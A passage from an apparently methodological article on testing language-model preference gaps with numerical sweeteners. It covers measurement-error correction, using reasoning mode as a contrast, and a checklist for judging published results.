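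An apparently easier way to estimate the error rate is to repeat each question and compare the choices. Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, found that people who saw the same choice twice gave the same answer only about 75% of the time. If each answer independently had the same chance of being wrong, that chance would be about 15%, and measured effects would be about 71% of their true size.

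Their correction assumes that each person really prefers one of the two options. That assumption isn't justified in a sweetening test. A model that reads every salary perfectly but chooses at random between two jobs it can't rank would repeat its choice only half the time, and the correction would treat this preference gap as measurement error.

For most tests, rewriting the amounts is the best first step. If that fails, dropping whole items under a preset rule is usually easier to defend than a large correction. When the correction factor is close to 1, a tester can report both the corrected and uncorrected results. If the two lead to different verdicts, the result is inconclusive.

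### Reasoning mode as a contrast

A tester who suspects that a model misread a raise can rerun the test with reasoning mode on, but a changed choice doesn't by itself show that the model had misread the number. Suppose the raise has no effect with reasoning off, but the model starts to choose the hospital when it can reason first. Reasoning may have corrected a misreading of the salary, or it may have changed the preference that the model expresses.

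*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) compared five models with reasoning on and off across 100 moral scenarios. The majority verdict changed in 1% of scenarios for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 9% for Qwen3.5. Better number reading is unlikely to explain most of these changes, since the scenarios were mainly about moral principles. Some of the changes may be due to chance, because Madur asked each question only three times per setting, and some models' answers varied between those runs on up to 7 of the 100 scenarios.

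There is also good evidence that reasoning helps models use numbers. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that reasoning made models' choices between gambles depend more sharply on expected value. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) asked Qwen3 models to compare entities by a numerical property and found that reasoning raised accuracy by 5 to 9 percentage points. But in many of the written steps, the model seemed to settle on an answer before recalling any numbers. Written steps that mention both salaries therefore don't prove that the model used them to choose.

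Reasoning doesn't always help. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), sources with impossible statistics influenced models almost as much as sources with valid ones, whether reasoning was on or off.

Testing the model in both modes can still narrow down the explanations, provided the tester repeats the comparison probe in each.

| Comparison probe | Effect of the raise on the choice | Likely explanation |
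|---|---|---|
| Fails with reasoning off, passes with it on | Only with reasoning on | Better reading, more weight on pay, or both |
| Passes in both modes | Only with reasoning on | Probably more weight on pay |
| Fails with reasoning off, passes with it on | None in either mode | A possible gap with reasoning on, and no verdict with it off |
| Passes in both modes | None in either mode | A possible gap in both modes |

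The first row is the hardest to interpret, but the free-lunch sweetener can help. If reasoning also makes the model respond more strongly to free lunches, it has probably changed how the model weighs benefits in general. If only the response to the salary changes, better number reading becomes a more likely explanation, although reasoning could also have drawn the model's attention to pay in particular.

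The tester can also leave reasoning off and state the £500 difference in the prompt. If the raise then affects the choice, the effect does not require reasoning, though the new wording may have caused it by stressing money.

Models can reason by very different amounts under the same setting. With reasoning on in Madur's experiment, Claude wrote an average of 33 reasoning tokens per answer and Qwen3.5 wrote 2,639. Gemini's "off" condition used its minimal reasoning setting because the developer offered no way to turn reasoning off completely. A difference between two models may therefore reflect how much each one reasoned.

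### Checklist for judging a published result

These questions apply to any study that reports a preference gap after a numerical sweetener failed to change a model's choice.

1. **Does the study give the exact prompts and settings?** Readers need to see how it wrote the amounts, which model version it used, and whether reasoning and random sampling were on.
2. **Did the model choose A+ over A?** Without this dominance check on the same amounts, the study has not established that the model treated the sweetener as an improvement.
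3. **Could the model read the amounts in those prompts?** The study should report accuracy for each pair of amounts, not just an average.
4. **Did a larger sweetener change the choice?** If not, the model may have ignored the amount or always named the same option.
5. **Did the study sweeten both options?** Improving only one can't rule out a slight preference for the other.
6. **Are the results separate for each order of the options?** An average near 50% may come from a model that almost always names the first one.
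7. **Did the result survive a rewriting control?** For example, 9.8% and 9.80% should lead to the same choice.
8. **Is there an equivalence test with a margin fixed in advance?** The margin should be smaller than the shift expected from an indifferent model.
9. **How many different items did the study use?** Thousands of runs of one pair of jobs say little about other jobs, and the confidence interval should reflect variation between items.
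10. **Did the study drop or correct any data?** It should state the rule, when it set the rule, and the results with and without the change. If it corrected for reading errors, it should also give the correction factor and its uncertainty.
11. **Does the conclusion match the test?** A gap found with £500 and reasoning off may not exist with reasoning on, and calling it a gap at all assumes that the model's preferences are transitive.
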